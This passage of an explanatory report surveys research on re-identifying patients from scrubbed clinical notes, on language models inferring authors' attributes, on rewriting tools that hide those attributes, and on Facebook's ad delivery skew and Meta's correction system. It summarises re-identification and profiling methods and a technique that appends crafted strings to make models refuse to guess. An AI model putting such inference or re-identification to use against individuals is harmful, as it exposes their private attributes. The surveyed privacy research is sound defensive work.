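The attacker also had a complete list of the hospital's patients, which few outsiders have. Jiang and colleagues accept this, but argue that picking at random was a weak final step. An attacker could instead search social media for the dressage rider, or have an AI agent do it. Both points are reasonable, so 0.34% is neither an upper nor a lower limit on the risk in practice.

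### A 9% re-identification rate in 2024

An earlier experiment at another New York hospital reached a much higher figure. In *DIRI*, Morris, Campion and colleagues (2024) used notes about heart failure patients at Weill Cornell Medicine. They trained one network to turn scrubbed notes into lists of numbers and another to do the same for patient profiles, so that each note's list would be close to that of its patient's profile. Even after the most effective of three scrubbing tools had masked more than 20% of the text, the system matched 9% of notes to the right patient in a database of several thousand.

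That is about 26 times the rate in the NYU study, but the two figures don't show that re-identification became harder between 2024 and 2026. The Weill Cornell profiles could include a birth date, street address and medical record number, whereas the NYU attacker had six broad attributes. The Weill Cornell team also chose notes that contained as many of the profile details as possible. Choosing these notes and feeding the system longer passages raised its accuracy in training from 5% to 90%.

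Some of the 9% probably reflects poor scrubbing. Morris and colleagues found that about half of the correct matches among heavily masked notes depended on quasi-identifiers. In one case the system found the only patient in the database with a particular age, sex and city of origin. Safe Harbor normally requires the hospital to remove the city, so the tool had missed a listed identifier.

### Newer measurements

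A patient can also become easier to identify during a conversation. In *K-anonymity decay in multi-turn clinical large language model conversations*, Weatherhead, Hasan and colleagues (2026) simulated doctors describing a patient to a chatbot one fact at a time, without giving any identifier on the HIPAA list. After each fact, the researchers counted how many of 133,262 computer-generated patients still matched.

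The patient's age to the nearest decade left a median of about 13,700 matches. It took a median of seven facts, including sex, race and main diagnosis, to bring the number below five. By the end, 79.9% of the 5,000 sampled patients were in a group of fewer than five, and 64.6% were unique. When the doctor gave the rarest facts first, it took a median of four facts to get below five matches.

These are counts of matching records, and nobody was identified. To identify someone, an attacker would need a database that linked the same medical facts to names. The counts would be higher in a larger population. But the first few facts are enough to target a group, even when thousands of people still match.

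Other recent work measures how many identifiers scrubbing tools miss. In *Institution-Specific LLM Prompting Recovers PHI That De-identification Systems and Their Gold Standards*, Palacios, Neeley and colleagues (2026) tested tools on 100 notes from a children's cancer service in Texas. Human annotators had marked 5,322 identifiers in the notes. Two purpose-built systems found 75.9% and 80.1% of them, although the first ran without the list of patient details it normally uses. Claude Sonnet 4.6, a language model from Anthropic, found 96.0%. The models also flagged 414 items that the annotators had not marked, many of them local terms such as the hospital's initials. An expert reviewed 49 of these items and judged all of them to be real identifiers.

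Performance can also drop sharply when a tool moves to a new hospital. *A local language model layered with rule-based and neural detectors* (2026) cites a trained system that found only 39% of the names in one set of nursing notes, where simpler dictionary tools found 97%. Training on local notes can produce very good results. In *Harnessing Moderate-Sized Language Models for Reliable Patient Data Deidentification*, a fairly small model left names in only 4 of 3,000 emergency department notes, and one of those names was a patient's.

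Language models are therefore improving scrubbing as well as making re-identification easier. But removing every identifier would still leave the diagnosis, the pregnancy and the dressage in the notes.

### The case for de-identification

Defenders of de-identification don't promise zero risk, and HHS says that some risk remains after either method. Defenders instead estimate how likely a given recipient is to identify someone, then change the data or restrict access until the risk is acceptably small. Khaled El Emam, whose work on k-anonymity and hospital prescription records HHS cites, is a leading advocate of this approach.

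On this view, an attacker can identify a unique record only with a source that contains names and a way to link it to the record. Blood pressure readings might single out one patient in a hospital, but there is no public register of blood pressures to compare them with. Where public sources do exist, coarser data makes people much harder to single out. HHS cites estimates that the combination of full birth date, sex and five-digit ZIP code is unique for more than half of Americans, whereas the combination of year of birth, sex and the first three digits of the ZIP code is unique for about 0.04%.

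The NYU experiment can also support this side. Even with a full patient database and a model trained on the hospital's own notes, the attacker picked the wrong person more than 99.6% of the time. A thief who stole the original notes would have the names without an attack. For someone worried about blackmail or a curious neighbour after a data breach, that difference matters most.

Identifiers left in training notes can also help a model reveal a patient's diagnoses. Ronaghi, Tonekaboni and colleagues (2026), in *Clinically Grounded Privacy Evaluation of Medical LMs*, trained a language model on 378,035 notes with the identifiers left in. When they gave it only public facts about a patient, such as age, occupation and marital status, it revealed sensitive diagnoses no better than chance. When they gave it the patient's name, birth date, last visit date, doctor and clinic, its AUC rose to 91%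 for abortion and 82% for HIV. The identifiers linked the prompt to the patient's history, and scrubbing the notes before training should remove much of that link.

Withholding hospital notes would also prevent some research. Ford, Pillinger and colleagues (2025), in *What is the patient re-identification risk from using de-identified clinical free text*, point out that some information about mental health, pathology and scans exists only in written notes. If researchers can't use the notes, patients in those fields lose out compared with patients whose conditions are recorded as codes. After reviewing the evidence, they conclude that the risk of re-identification is "very low" when de-identified notes stay in secure data environments. BIDMC, a Boston hospital, reports a similar conclusion in *Risks of Sharing De-Identified Health Care Data for Research Purposes Are Low* (2022), its account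 of a study that began with a search of the medical literature. However, a literature search can find only published cases, and a company that quietly re-identified patients would have little reason to publish.

Ford and colleagues' conclusion also depends on controls that Safe Harbor doesn't require. In the British systems they describe, researchers need accreditation, must report any identifier they come across, and usually need an ethics committee to approve their projects. A US hospital can sell Safe Harbor notes without attaching any conditions.

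This evidence concerns whether someone can identify a patient. Defenders of HIPAA's de-identification standard could fairly answer that it was never meant to hide group membership, and that hiding it would often defeat the purpose of sharing the notes. Researchers cannot use notes that conceal patients' sex to find out whether women with heart failure get worse care than men. That makes controls on use more promising than further deletion, because an ethics committee can approve a study of unequal treatment and reject a project to price insurance by neighbourhood, even if both need the same notes. Jiang and colleagues, who criticise Safe Harbor, also recommend vetting researchers, auditing their access and telling patients how others use their data.

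## Text rewritten to hide the author's attributes

Masking tools leave slang, habits and life events in a text because they look only for certain kinds of word. A language model can spot those cues, so it could presumably help remove them too. Since 2024, researchers have been building tools on this principle, which is called adversarial anonymisation.

### One model guesses, another rewrites

Staab, Vero and colleagues (2024), the team behind the 2023 Reddit study, introduced the method in *Language Models Are Advanced Anonymizers*. The user first lists the attributes to hide. One model, the adversary, guesses them from the text and explains which cues it relied on. A second model uses the explanation to delete or reword those cues. The adversary then guesses again from the new version alone. The loop continues until the adversary can't infer any of the listed attributes or the loop has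 run for a set number of rounds.

The adversary might first guess that the insurance customer is over seventy, because she writes in her letter that her husband retired nineteen years ago. The second model could shorten that sentence to "I have been with you for many years". In the next round, the adversary might point to the pension, which the second model would change to "my income".

The loop repeats because a single remaining cue can reveal an attribute. Staab and colleagues give the example of someone who was nine when the first iPhone came out and is now 25. If a tool masks only one of these facts, the other still reveals the writer's age.

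The team tested the loop on 426 of their Reddit profiles. GPT-4 correctly guessed 86.7% of the attributes from the original comments and 66.3% after Azure's tool had masked them. When GPT-4 also rewrote the comments, the figure fell to 45.3% after three rounds and 41.6% after five. Two rounds with the adversary's explanations hid more than five rounds without them.

Fifty people also judged rewritten and masked versions of made-up texts. On a scale from 0 to 1, the rewritten texts scored 0.89 for readability, compared with 0.38 for the masked ones, and 0.73 for keeping the original meaning, compared with 0.47. The rewritten texts' score for meaning dropped from 0.79 after one round of rewriting to 0.67 after three.

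The model can still guess some attributes correctly after the specific cues are gone. When a writer discussed shades of lipstick, the model still guessed that she was a woman after the rewriting loop had removed every mention of her sex. Staab and colleagues leave open whether such an attribute counts as hidden, but a cosmetics company choosing whom to send an advert would not consider it hidden.

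### Which attributes rewriting hides

The rewriting loop hid cities much better than countries. GPT-4 named the right city for 24.6% of the relevant profiles after Azure's masking and for 1.3% after three rounds of rewriting. For countries, the figures were 59.2% and 46.1%. The city would be most useful to someone trying to find the writer, but an advertiser may need only the country.

Shen, Xu and colleagues found a similar pattern with a newer model, DeepSeek-V3.2, in *You Only Anonymize What Is Not Intent-Relevant* (2026). They compared Azure's tool, the 2024 loop and their own tool, IntentAnony, which tries to keep whatever the writer's purpose requires. The table gives the percentage of correct guesses on one of their two sets of Reddit-style texts.

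| Attribute | Original text | Azure | 2024 loop | IntentAnony |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Location | 59.3 | 10.2 | 16.3 | 9.8 |
| Place of birth | 54.9 | 15.5 | 9.9 | 9.9 |
| Occupation | 57.4 | 34.7 | 23.1 | 20.4 |
| Relationship status | 75.7 | 48.6 | 44.6 | 33.8 |
| Education | 76.5 | 64.3 | 52.0 | 54.1 |
| Age | 50.0 | 37.9 | 32.9 | 40.0 |
| Sex | 89.0 | 78.7 | 74.8 | 73.2 |
| Income | 73.6 | 75.5 | 67.9 | 74.5 |

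Once the cues are removed from the text, a model will rarely guess the right city, because there are thousands. Sex and income have only a few possible values, so some of the remaining correct guesses about them must be luck. Still, the tools barely changed the result for income, one of the attributes a seller would most like to know.

*Stop Tracking Me! Proactive Defense Against Attribute Inference Attack in LLMs* (Yan, Liang and colleagues, 2026) argues that rewriting alone cannot protect attributes with so few categories. Its method also adds a short string to the end of the text, chosen by trial and error to make a model refuse to guess. Together, the rewriting and the string cut the accuracy of models' guesses from around 50% to below 5% on openly available models. Finding the string requires access to the probabilities a model assigns to its next words, so the team could use only the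 rewriting on closed models. The string also does not stop a human reader from inferring the attributes.

### Removing a cue or planting a false one

A rewriting tool can delete the sentence "The pension comes on the 28th", make it more general ("My income arrives on the 28th") or replace it with a false cue ("My salary comes on the 28th"). Deleting or generalising the sentence removes information about the writer's age, whereas the false cue suggests that she is still of working age.

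*IncogniText* (Frikha, Walha and colleagues, 2025) rewrites text to suggest a false value for the attribute, chosen by the user or at random. On 525 synthetic conversations, this reduced a model's accuracy at guessing the attribute from 71.2% to 7.2%. The 2024 loop reduced accuracy to 43.2% in the same test, although its inventors had reported 26% on this dataset using GPT-4 for both rewriting and guessing. On 196 real Reddit posts, IncogniText reduced accuracy from 73.0% to 12.8%, and the loop reduced it to 40.8%.

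The false cues make the rewritten text somewhat less faithful to the original. An AI judge gave IncogniText's versions of the synthetic conversations 92.2 out of 100 for usefulness and the loop's versions 98.8, partly because the judge counted the planted cues as fabrications. Frikha and colleagues reply that the writer wants those fabrications.

False cues have another weakness when an attribute has only two values. IncogniText removed at least 90% of the correct guesses for every attribute except income, so the model guessed sex correctly at most 10% of the time. If it always answered "man" or "woman", anyone who knew that the writer had used the tool could reverse the answer and be right at least 90% of the time. Planting the false cue for a random half of users would prevent this, but the other half's text would still contain true cues.

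### Confident mistakes

A tool meant only to hide an attribute might accidentally plant a false cue. In *Sanitization or Deception?*, Paudel, Mandal and colleagues give the example of a tool that replaces a man's male emoji with a female one. The adversary's accuracy falls, but it now predicts with high confidence that he is a woman.

The team measured the adversary's confidence as well as its accuracy to see how often this happens. Three models rewrote synthetic Reddit-style comments, first with instructions to hide an attribute and then to suggest a false value for it. Llama 3.3, acting as the adversary, tried to guess the attribute each time and gave a confidence score.

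When GPT-4.1 was told to rewrite text to hide the author's sex, accuracy fell by about 37% and confidence by about 16%, averaged across topics. When it was told to mislead instead, accuracy fell by about 79% but confidence by only about 4%. The other models and attributes broadly followed this pattern, except that DeepSeek's attempts to mislead were weaker. These percentages are converted from the paper's logarithmic scores.

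According to the paper's abstract, sanitising sometimes deceives. The averages are more reassuring, because confidence stayed high mainly when the models had been told to mislead. But the averages could still hide individual cases like the emoji, and a model's self-reported confidence is a rough measure.

Paudel and colleagues also suggest that income is so hard to hide because it is tied to people's jobs and way of life, which a tool can't easily disguise without changing what the text is about.

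A wrong label matters because companies act on labels whether or not they are right. If a system mistakes someone for a student, that person may see the wrong health services or financial products. Frikha and colleagues explain IncogniText with an example that disguises a middle-income writer as a low-income one. Because of that disguise, the insurer in the first section could put the writer on the instalment plan, which would cost them $100.

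The average gap, D × (t − f), depends on how false cues change the labels. If the cues reversed every label, t would be 0 and f would be 1, and the people outside the group would pay the fee instead. If the cues made the labels random, t and f would both be 0.5, so the gap would disappear, but half of all customers would pay. Even if a tool hid the attribute perfectly, the insurer would still have to decide how to treat customers it couldn't classify, and it could put them all on the plan.

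### People rewriting their own messages

People could also edit their own text, but they would have to know what it reveals. *Beyond PII* (Wang, Taft and colleagues, 2025) tested how well 240 people in the United States could judge this. Each participant read four short synthetic texts and rated how likely a language model was to infer each of eight attributes. Every text was chosen because it revealed one of those attributes.

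On average, participants recognised the revealed attribute 48% of the time. Random answers would have scored 40%, because two of the five points on the rating scale counted as a yes. They did best on location (67%) and worst on occupation (21%). Only 8% of participants recognised all four attributes, and 14% recognised none.

The researchers then told participants which attribute the text revealed and asked them to rewrite it. Only 28% of the rewrites stopped a model from inferring the attribute. ChatGPT succeeded with 50% of the texts. Rescriber, a tool that flags personal details in prompts, succeeded with 24% when it replaced the details with placeholders and 12% when it generalised them. Those two figures cover only the 78% of texts in which Rescriber found something to change. Its makers designed it to catch stated details, not implied ones. The study used only 32 texts, so the comparison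 between tools is rough.

Paraphrasing was the most common approach, but it often left the cue in place. One text implied that its writer was a taxi driver by mentioning "driving them around". A participant changed this to giving people rides, and the model still inferred the job. ChatGPT hid the job by removing the driving altogether. However, ChatGPT failed to hide the city in a ghost story about the Residenz, a palace in Munich. It wrote "a famous palace" but kept the executed monarch and the ornate halls. A participant hid the city by writing "the local ghost story spot" and cutting the other details.

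Wang and colleagues closely examined 124 rewrites. Paraphrasing worked in 37% of cases, deletion in 63%, generalisation in 67%, deliberate vagueness in 71%, and planting false or irrelevant information in 58%. They deliberately picked similar numbers of successes and failures, so these rates are useful only for comparing the strategies. The rates for vagueness and planted information are also based on fewer than 15 rewrites each.

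### Tests that surface checks miss

A tool can look effective because the test is too easy. Many evaluations count how many listed identifiers a tool removes, or how many words the sanitised text still shares with the original. *A False Sense of Privacy* (Xin, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2025) instead measured how much of the original's meaning remained in the sanitised text.

Their simulated attacker knew three facts about a person, worded differently from the original record, and searched a sanitised dataset for the best match. The researchers then checked how much of the person's original record the match still revealed. They tested this on patient descriptions from medical exam questions and on real conversations with ChatGPT.

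After Azure's tool masked the patient descriptions, the attacker still found the right record 79% of the time, compared with 92% for the untouched text. By the meaning-based measure, 74% of the information was still available. On a check based on shared wording, the masked records scored 0.73 out of 1 for privacy, only slightly above the 0.71 for the untouched records.

Much of that 74% was the patient's symptoms and test results, which are needed to answer the exam questions. A model answered 69% of them correctly with the original descriptions and 67% with the masked ones. The 2024 loop left only 47% of the information available, and the model's score dropped to 62%.

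*RAT-Bench* (Krčo, Yao and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 tools by testing whether an attacker could still identify the person described in a text. It used generated texts about fictional people based on US census data. A person counted as identified if the attacker recovered an identifier such as a phone number, or enough other facts to narrow the US population to fewer than five people.

When a text stated the facts plainly, the attacker identified everyone from the original and an average of 44% of people after a tool had processed it. The tools made little difference when the text only implied the facts, lowering the average identification rate from 32% to 28%. Azure's tool had one of the lowest identification rates overall, but it often deleted harmless text as well.

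The researchers tested the 2024 loop separately. It cut the rate for plainly stated facts to 2% when given a complete list of the 15 details to hide, but the rate was 44% when it was given only five of them. This is a serious limitation against targeting, because the user has to know in advance which attributes a company will use. Someone who asks the tool to hide age and income may not think of a recent bereavement. Krčo and colleagues also measured only identification, so a tool could get a perfect score even if every text still revealed the writer's sex.

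### Differential privacy

None of these tools guarantees that an author's attributes stay hidden, since a better model might find cues that the adversary missed. Differential privacy offers a different guarantee, which is a limit on how much the result of an analysis can depend on any one person's data.

Let X and X′ be two datasets that differ only in one person's record. A procedure M, which includes some randomness, is differentially private if for every set S of possible results

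**Pr[M(X) is in S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(X′) is in S]**

The number ε (epsilon) sets the strength of the guarantee, and a smaller ε makes it stronger. One person's participation can make a result at most about 10.5% more likely when ε = 0.1, but up to 20 times as likely when ε = 3.

Suppose a study finds that 1,500 of 10,000 smokers developed lung cancer. One person can change that count by at most one. To achieve ε = 0.1, the standard method adds random noise to the count, typically about 10 up or down, so the published rate would usually be between 14.9% and 15.1%. A reader could learn almost nothing about whether a particular smoker was counted as a case, but would still learn how common the disease is among smokers.

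Dwork and Roth use a similar example in their textbook, *The Algorithmic Foundations of Differential Privacy* (2014). A study shows that smoking causes cancer, and an insurer raises the premiums of a man it knows to be a smoker. The study harmed him, but it would have done so just as much if he had not taken part, so differential privacy doesn't treat the harm as a leak of his information. It deliberately allows such harms, because a guarantee that blocked conclusions about smokers in general would also block the research.

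The same reasoning applies to a language model trained with differential privacy on customers' letters. The model would reveal little about any one customer, but it could still learn that people whose husbands retired long ago tend to be old, and apply that to the next letter it received.

The guarantee can also make the text less useful. Xin and colleagues trained GPT-2, a small model from 2019, to write synthetic patient descriptions in place of the real ones. Adding differential privacy reduced the share of information available to the attacker from 48% to 10%. But the model taking the medical exam then scored 42%, lower than the 44% it got with no patient description. One synthetic patient, generated with the stricter setting of ε = 3, had both a normal physical examination and tenderness throughout the back and limbs.

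The 10% and 42% figures come from ε = 1024. At that setting, e^ε has 445 digits, so the formal guarantee was practically meaningless. The protection presumably came from the noise added in training, which garbled the text. A stronger model might write more coherent records.

### When the question reveals the group

A woman who asks which heartburn medicines are safe at thirty weeks of pregnancy can't hide that she is pregnant, because the answer depends on it. If a tool changed her pregnancy to "a health condition", the advice could be useless or dangerous. Someone who asks whether to start drawing a pension now or wait for a larger one has to give at least a rough age. A better rewriting tool would not help either of them, because they can't get a useful answer without revealing the fact that puts them in a segment.

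Grötzner and Tippe measured this kind of loss in *Operationalizing the Motivated Intruder*. Their tool rewrites prompts before they leave an organisation, and is designed to make details general enough to fit at least five people. Human raters compared the answers to 127 original and rewritten prompts. They found a severe loss of usefulness in 18% of cases, compared with 22% for Presidio, a standard masking tool from Microsoft.

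In one prompt, a user wanted career advice that depended on a specific published paper and a niche research topic. Removing those details would have made the question impossible to answer properly, so the tool left them in. In another prompt, the tool replaced the name of the software but kept the error code. The code was meaningless without the name, and the user got generic advice.

Defenders of rewriting can reply that few tasks need everything in a message. IntentAnony therefore identifies the purpose of a text, decides how much of each attribute that purpose requires, and rewrites the rest. On the texts in the table above, attributes were guessed correctly about as often after IntentAnony as after the 2024 loop (35.3% compared with 36.5% on average), and IntentAnony scored much higher for preserving meaning (0.96 compared with 0.83). On Shen and colleagues' other dataset, it again preserved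 more meaning, but attributes were guessed correctly more often (41.0% compared with 33.4%).

The insurance customer's letter could become "My income arrives on the 28th. Could I pay this month's premium then?" The insurer's model might still infer that she is short of money, but little in the letter would suggest that she is old or ill. That would be an improvement if the insurer needs no other information. But if the insurer offers the free extension only to seriously ill customers, she has to mention the stroke to get it.

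## Facebook advertising after sensitive categories were removed

Unlike the insurance customer, who could only change what she wrote, a company can limit what sellers select by removing group labels from its targeting system. Facebook has done this several times since 2019, partly because of lawsuits, and researchers have measured the results by buying ads like any other customer. The changes removed attributes but did not de-identify anyone, since Facebook knows who its users are. Removing attributes ought to be a more direct way to stop group-level targeting than removing identifiers.

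### How an ad reaches a person

An advertiser starts by supplying text and an image, setting a budget and choosing an audience. *Discrimination through optimization* (Ali, Korolova and colleagues, 2019) describes the main ways to choose the audience. The advertiser can select people by age, sex, location or any of more than 1,000 other attributes. It can also upload a list of people, such as its customers, or ask for a "Lookalike Audience" of users who resemble them.

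Facebook then decides who in that audience sees the ad. Whenever it has space to show a user an ad, it holds an auction among the ads aimed at that user. Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, give the formula that ranks them:

**total value = advertiser's bid × estimated action rate + ad quality score**

The estimated action rate is Facebook's prediction of how likely the user is to click, or to do whatever else the advertiser wants. Advertisers generally set a budget and let Facebook bid for them.

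Suppose a supermarket bids $2 per click on a job ad, and Facebook predicts a 3% chance that one user will click and a 1% chance that another will. Ignoring ad quality, the ad is worth 6 cents in the auction for the first user and 2 cents in the auction for the second. A rival ad worth 4 cents in both auctions loses the first and wins the second, so only the first user sees the job ad. If Facebook predicts higher click rates for women than for men, mostly women will see the ad, even though the supermarket aimed it at everyone.

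### Skewed delivery to identical audiences

Ali and colleagues spent more than $8,500 on hundreds of ads to find out whether this happens. They aimed ads at the same audience and varied the budget or the content.

Budget alone changed who saw an ad. With very low budgets, more than 55% of viewers were men, and with high budgets fewer than 45% were, probably because other advertisers bid more for women and a low-budget ad loses those auctions.

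The ad's content had a far larger effect on who saw it. Ads about bodybuilding reached audiences that were over 80% male, and ads about cosmetics reached audiences over 90% female. Among the job ads, those for lumber work reached an audience that was 90% male and 72% white, those for supermarket cashiers reached one that was 85% female, and those for taxi companies reached one that was 75% Black. Some housing ads reached an audience that was about 72% Black, while others reached one that was about 51% Black.

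These differences could have arisen because users reacted to the ads and Facebook learned from their clicks. To test this, the researchers made stereotypically male and female images more than 98% transparent. People saw a blank white square, but software could still read the picture. Facebook still delivered the ads differently depending on the hidden image, so its software had probably classified the image and predicted who would respond before anyone clicked.

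The researchers chose many of these subjects because they were stereotypical, so the figures show how skewed delivery can become but don't measure the skew for a typical job or housing ad.

### Audiences built without age, sex or postcode

Advertisers could also exclude groups deliberately. In 2016, ProPublica journalists bought housing ads that excluded users with particular "ethnic affinities". The National Fair Housing Alliance and other groups sued Facebook in 2018, and Facebook agreed in a March 2019 settlement to restrict targeting for housing, job and credit ads.

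In one of the changes, Facebook replaced its Lookalike Audiences tool for these ads with "Special Ad Audiences", which still matched people by their online behaviour but ignored age, sex, relationship status, religious views, political views, school, ZIP code and the profile field "interested in".

Sapiezynski, Ghosh and colleagues (2019), in *Algorithms that "Don't See Color"*, compared Facebook's Lookalike Audiences with its Special Ad Audiences. They made lists of 10,000 people from public voter records, which give each voter's age and sex and, in North Carolina, race. From each list they had Facebook build one audience of each type, each containing 1% of its US users. They then showed both audiences the same bland ad for Google Search.

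When everyone on the original list was a woman, women made up 96.1% of the people who saw the ad in the Lookalike Audience and 91.2% in the Special Ad Audience. A list of people aged 18 to 24 produced audiences that averaged about 22 years old with either tool, and a list of people over 65 produced audiences that averaged between 57 and 63.

Facebook doesn't tell advertisers the race or politics of the people who see their ads, so the researchers used its audience size estimates to work out what share of the North Carolina voters in each racial or political group an audience included.

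| People on the original list | Group of voters | Share in Lookalike Audience | Share in Special Ad Audience |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Black | Black | 61.0% | 62.3% |
| Black | White | 16.0% | 12.3% |
| White | White | 42.0% | 35.8% |
| White | Black | 16.9% | 10.4% |
| Democrats | Democrats | 51.6% | 42.2% |
| Democrats | Republicans | 31.8% | 25.8% |
| Republicans | Republicans | 50.0% | 47.0% |
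| Republicans | Democrats | 28.1% | 25.0% |

The difference between two shares is the t − f in the formula for the average gap. For the list of Black voters, it was 45 points with Lookalike Audiences, the original tool, and 50 points with Special Ad Audiences, the supposedly neutral one. That increase was probably chance, because Special Ad Audiences were slightly less skewed than Lookalike Audiences when the researchers repeated the race test with 20 new lists for each group. Most members of these audiences were not in the voter records, so Sapiezynski and colleagues treat the racial results as suggestive. The results for sex and age are firmer because they come from Facebook's own delivery reports.

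The team also took the role of an employer, Facebook itself, looking for people similar to its current staff. They generated millions of possible company email addresses, and Facebook matched about 11,000 of them to users. Men made up 88% of the people shown a job ad through the resulting Special Ad Audience, compared with 54% when the audience was built from a random list. An employer that used the tool to avoid discrimination would have advertised mainly to men.

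### How behaviour replaces the missing field

Sapiezynski and colleagues attribute the results to proxies in the remaining data about people's behaviour. They do not accuse Facebook of breaking its promise to ignore those fields.

Facebook doesn't publish the details of its matching, but a simplified example shows how this can work. Given a list of women, the software cannot look for other women. It can look for people with the same habits, such as following certain pages or clicking on certain products. Suppose it selects people who share four habits with the list, each of them three times as common among women as among men. If the population is half female and the habits are independent, the odds that a selected person is a woman are

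**3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 81 to 1, or about 99%**

Someone with only one of these habits has a 75% chance of being a woman. Several habits together give weaker evidence when they overlap, as with cues in a text, but a large system may have hundreds or thousands of habits to use.

Facebook could also have deleted the most revealing habits, but advertisers use the tool because those habits help find people like their customers. If an advertiser's customers are mostly women, many of the useful habits will also be proxies for sex.

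### The 2022 removals and settlement

In 2022, Facebook's parent company, Meta, removed targeting options related to health causes, sexual orientation, religious practices and political beliefs. *When Ads Become Profiles* (Chen, Tag and colleagues, 2026) points out that this limited what advertisers could select, but that the delivery system could still learn who responded to which ads.

That June, the US Justice Department sued Meta under the Fair Housing Act, which bans discrimination in housing and housing ads, and the two sides settled. Under the Justice Department's *Settlement Agreement* (2022), Meta denied wrongdoing, paid a $115,054 penalty and agreed to stop using Special Ad Audiences for housing. Cormican (2022) announced in *Updating Special Ad Audiences for housing, employment, credit advertisers* that Meta would also drop the tool for job and credit ads.

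The settlement also kept a ban on housing-ad targeting options that describe or relate to groups protected by the Act. It defines these options by their names, so an option with a neutral name could be allowed even if it mostly reached one group.

The larger change was to how Meta delivers ads. Meta had to build a Variance Reduction System (VRS), which compares the people who see a housing ad with those who could have seen it and adjusts delivery to make the two groups more similar.

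### Measuring groups in order to balance them

The VRS first works out what share of an ad's views each group should get. It takes everyone who fits the advertiser's criteria and has seen any ad on Meta's platforms in the past 30 days, and weights them by how many ads they saw. If men account for half of those views, their target share is 50%. The system then calculates

**variance = ½ × the sum, over all groups, of |target share − actual share|**

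If the ad's actual views are 40% men and 60% women, the variance is ½ × (0.1 + 0.1) = 0.1. Meta would have to move 10% of all views from women to men to reach the target of 50% each.

This calculation requires information about the attributes that Meta had removed from targeting. Users state their sex in their profiles, but Meta has to estimate their race from surnames and ZIP codes. It had previously barred the use of ZIP codes in Special Ad Audiences. In Dasanaike's Florida test, this kind of method correctly identified only 48.8% of Black voters. Meta uses the estimates only for totals, where some individual errors cancel out, but errors that mostly affect one group still distort the totals.

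When the variance is too high, the VRS raises or lowers the ad's bids for particular users. Imana and colleagues explain that the component that adjusts bids never receives a user's sex or race. It uses a numerical summary of the user and the latest variance measurement to predict which adjustment would help. That summary must contain proxies for sex and race, or the system could not determine whose bids to change. The correction therefore depends on the same kind of correlation that caused the skew.

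The settlement set targets for how many ads had to be balanced. Of the housing ads with at least 1,000 views, 91.7% must have a variance of no more than 10% by sex, and 81.0% must meet the same limit by estimated race. Guidehouse, the consultancy that checks compliance, confirmed that Meta met its targets from January to April 2024. However, it relies on figures from Meta and runs no test ads of its own.

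### What the correction achieved

Imana and colleagues tested Meta's Variance Reduction System (VRS) by running six ads, including ones for a hair product, golf, university courses and insurance, each with and without the system. They could not ask Meta to switch the VRS off for a housing ad, so they used ads for other things and falsely labelled one copy of each as housing to turn it on. Each copy ran for a day on a $20 budget and was aimed at 30,000 North Carolina voters, with equal numbers of Black and white men and women.

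The team ran 36 of these comparisons, half for race and half for sex. In all 18 race comparisons, the variance was above 10% without the VRS and below 10% with it, and in 15 of them the VRS brought it below 5%. Variance by sex was usually below 5% even without the VRS, so there was less to correct.

These figures probably make the VRS look somewhat better than it is. Outsiders can't see Meta's target shares, so the researchers estimated them by averaging the results of the ads that used the VRS. Those results were bound to be fairly close to their own average. Even so, the system clearly changed who saw the ads.

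On average, the VRS also reduced the number of people an ad reached for the same budget by 9.8% and raised the cost of reaching 1,000 people by 12.0%. In four of six tests with the hair product ad, both groups being compared saw less of the ad. The gap between two groups can shrink because the disadvantaged group gains or because the other group loses, and D × (t − f) does not distinguish between these cases.

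The settlement's targets have other gaps. The targets are based on views, not people, so an ad that 100 men see once and one woman sees 100 times counts as perfectly balanced. Every ad also counts equally, however many people see it. In a sample of 32,867 political ads, the largest 19% accounted for 78.9% of all views. If housing ads follow a similar pattern, Meta could leave most views uncorrected and still meet the 81% target. Imana and colleagues present this as a weakness in the rules, not as something Meta is known to do.

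They also tested a simpler method, which split each $20 budget equally among the four combinations of race and sex. In the vast majority of comparisons, it reached more people in each group than the VRS did. But it uses group labels even more openly, since someone has to sort the audience by race and sex before the ad runs.

### Where the system stands in 2026

Meta's *An Update on Our Ads Fairness Efforts* (2023) announced that the company would extend the VRS to job and credit ads, which the settlement did not require. Imana and colleagues found that 43–44% of the hair product ad's views went to Black users when they labelled it as housing, but 55–60% did when they labelled it as a job or credit ad, much closer to the 60–65% without the VRS. They tested only one ad this way, but the result suggests that Meta applied a weaker correction where it had no legal targets to meet.

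The legal obligation for housing ads was also temporary. The Justice Department said in 2023 that court oversight would last until June 27, 2026. Unless the parties extended the agreement, it no longer requires Meta to run the VRS.

Restrictions on what advertisers can select have lasted longer. ConductAtlas (2026), which tracks changes to companies' policies, recorded that Meta's help page for housing, job and financial ads was still in place in September 2026, though this doesn't show whether Meta still corrects delivery. Advertisers can still upload customer lists for these ads. In *Version 22.0*, its notes for software developers, Meta dropped a plan to restrict such lists more broadly, although it made certain lists ineligible from March 2025. These lists reflect any demographic skew among the advertiser's customers, whether or not the advertiser can select a group by label.

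### Inferring attributes from the ads people see

If ad delivery depends on who people are, the ads they see should reveal something about them. Chen and colleagues tested this with 435,314 ads seen by 891 Australian Facebook users between 2021 and 2023. The volunteers installed a browser plugin that recorded the ads they saw, and they reported their age, sex, income, education, employment and party preference.

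Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash first described each ad in words. For each browsing session, it then used these descriptions to summarize what the ads suggested about the user. Finally, it combined each user's session summaries to predict the six attributes. It had no access to the user's name, posts or clicks.

The researchers compared the model's guesses with random draws from Australian population statistics. The volunteers were not typical Australians, so the last column of the table adds a harder test, which is the score for always choosing the most common answer among the volunteers. That score is calculated from the paper's breakdown of the volunteers.

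| Attribute | Options | Gemini | Random draw | Most common answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sex | 2 | 74.9% | 49.9% | 63.5% |
| Age | 7 | 41.2% | 14.9% | 20.8% |
| Income | 12 | 9.1% | 8.3% | 16.5% |
| Education | 3 | 44.9% | 26.6% | 42.0% |
| Employment | 3 | 62.0% | 46.9% | 56.7% |
| Party preference | 5 | 39.9% | 19.9% | 37.1% |

The ads clearly revealed something about age and sex. Gemini's age guesses were off by less than one bracket on average. For education and party preference, Gemini did only about three points better than always giving the most common answer, though it beat random guessing by a wide margin. For income, it did worse than always giving the most common answer, although its wrong guesses tended to be closer to the right bracket than random ones.

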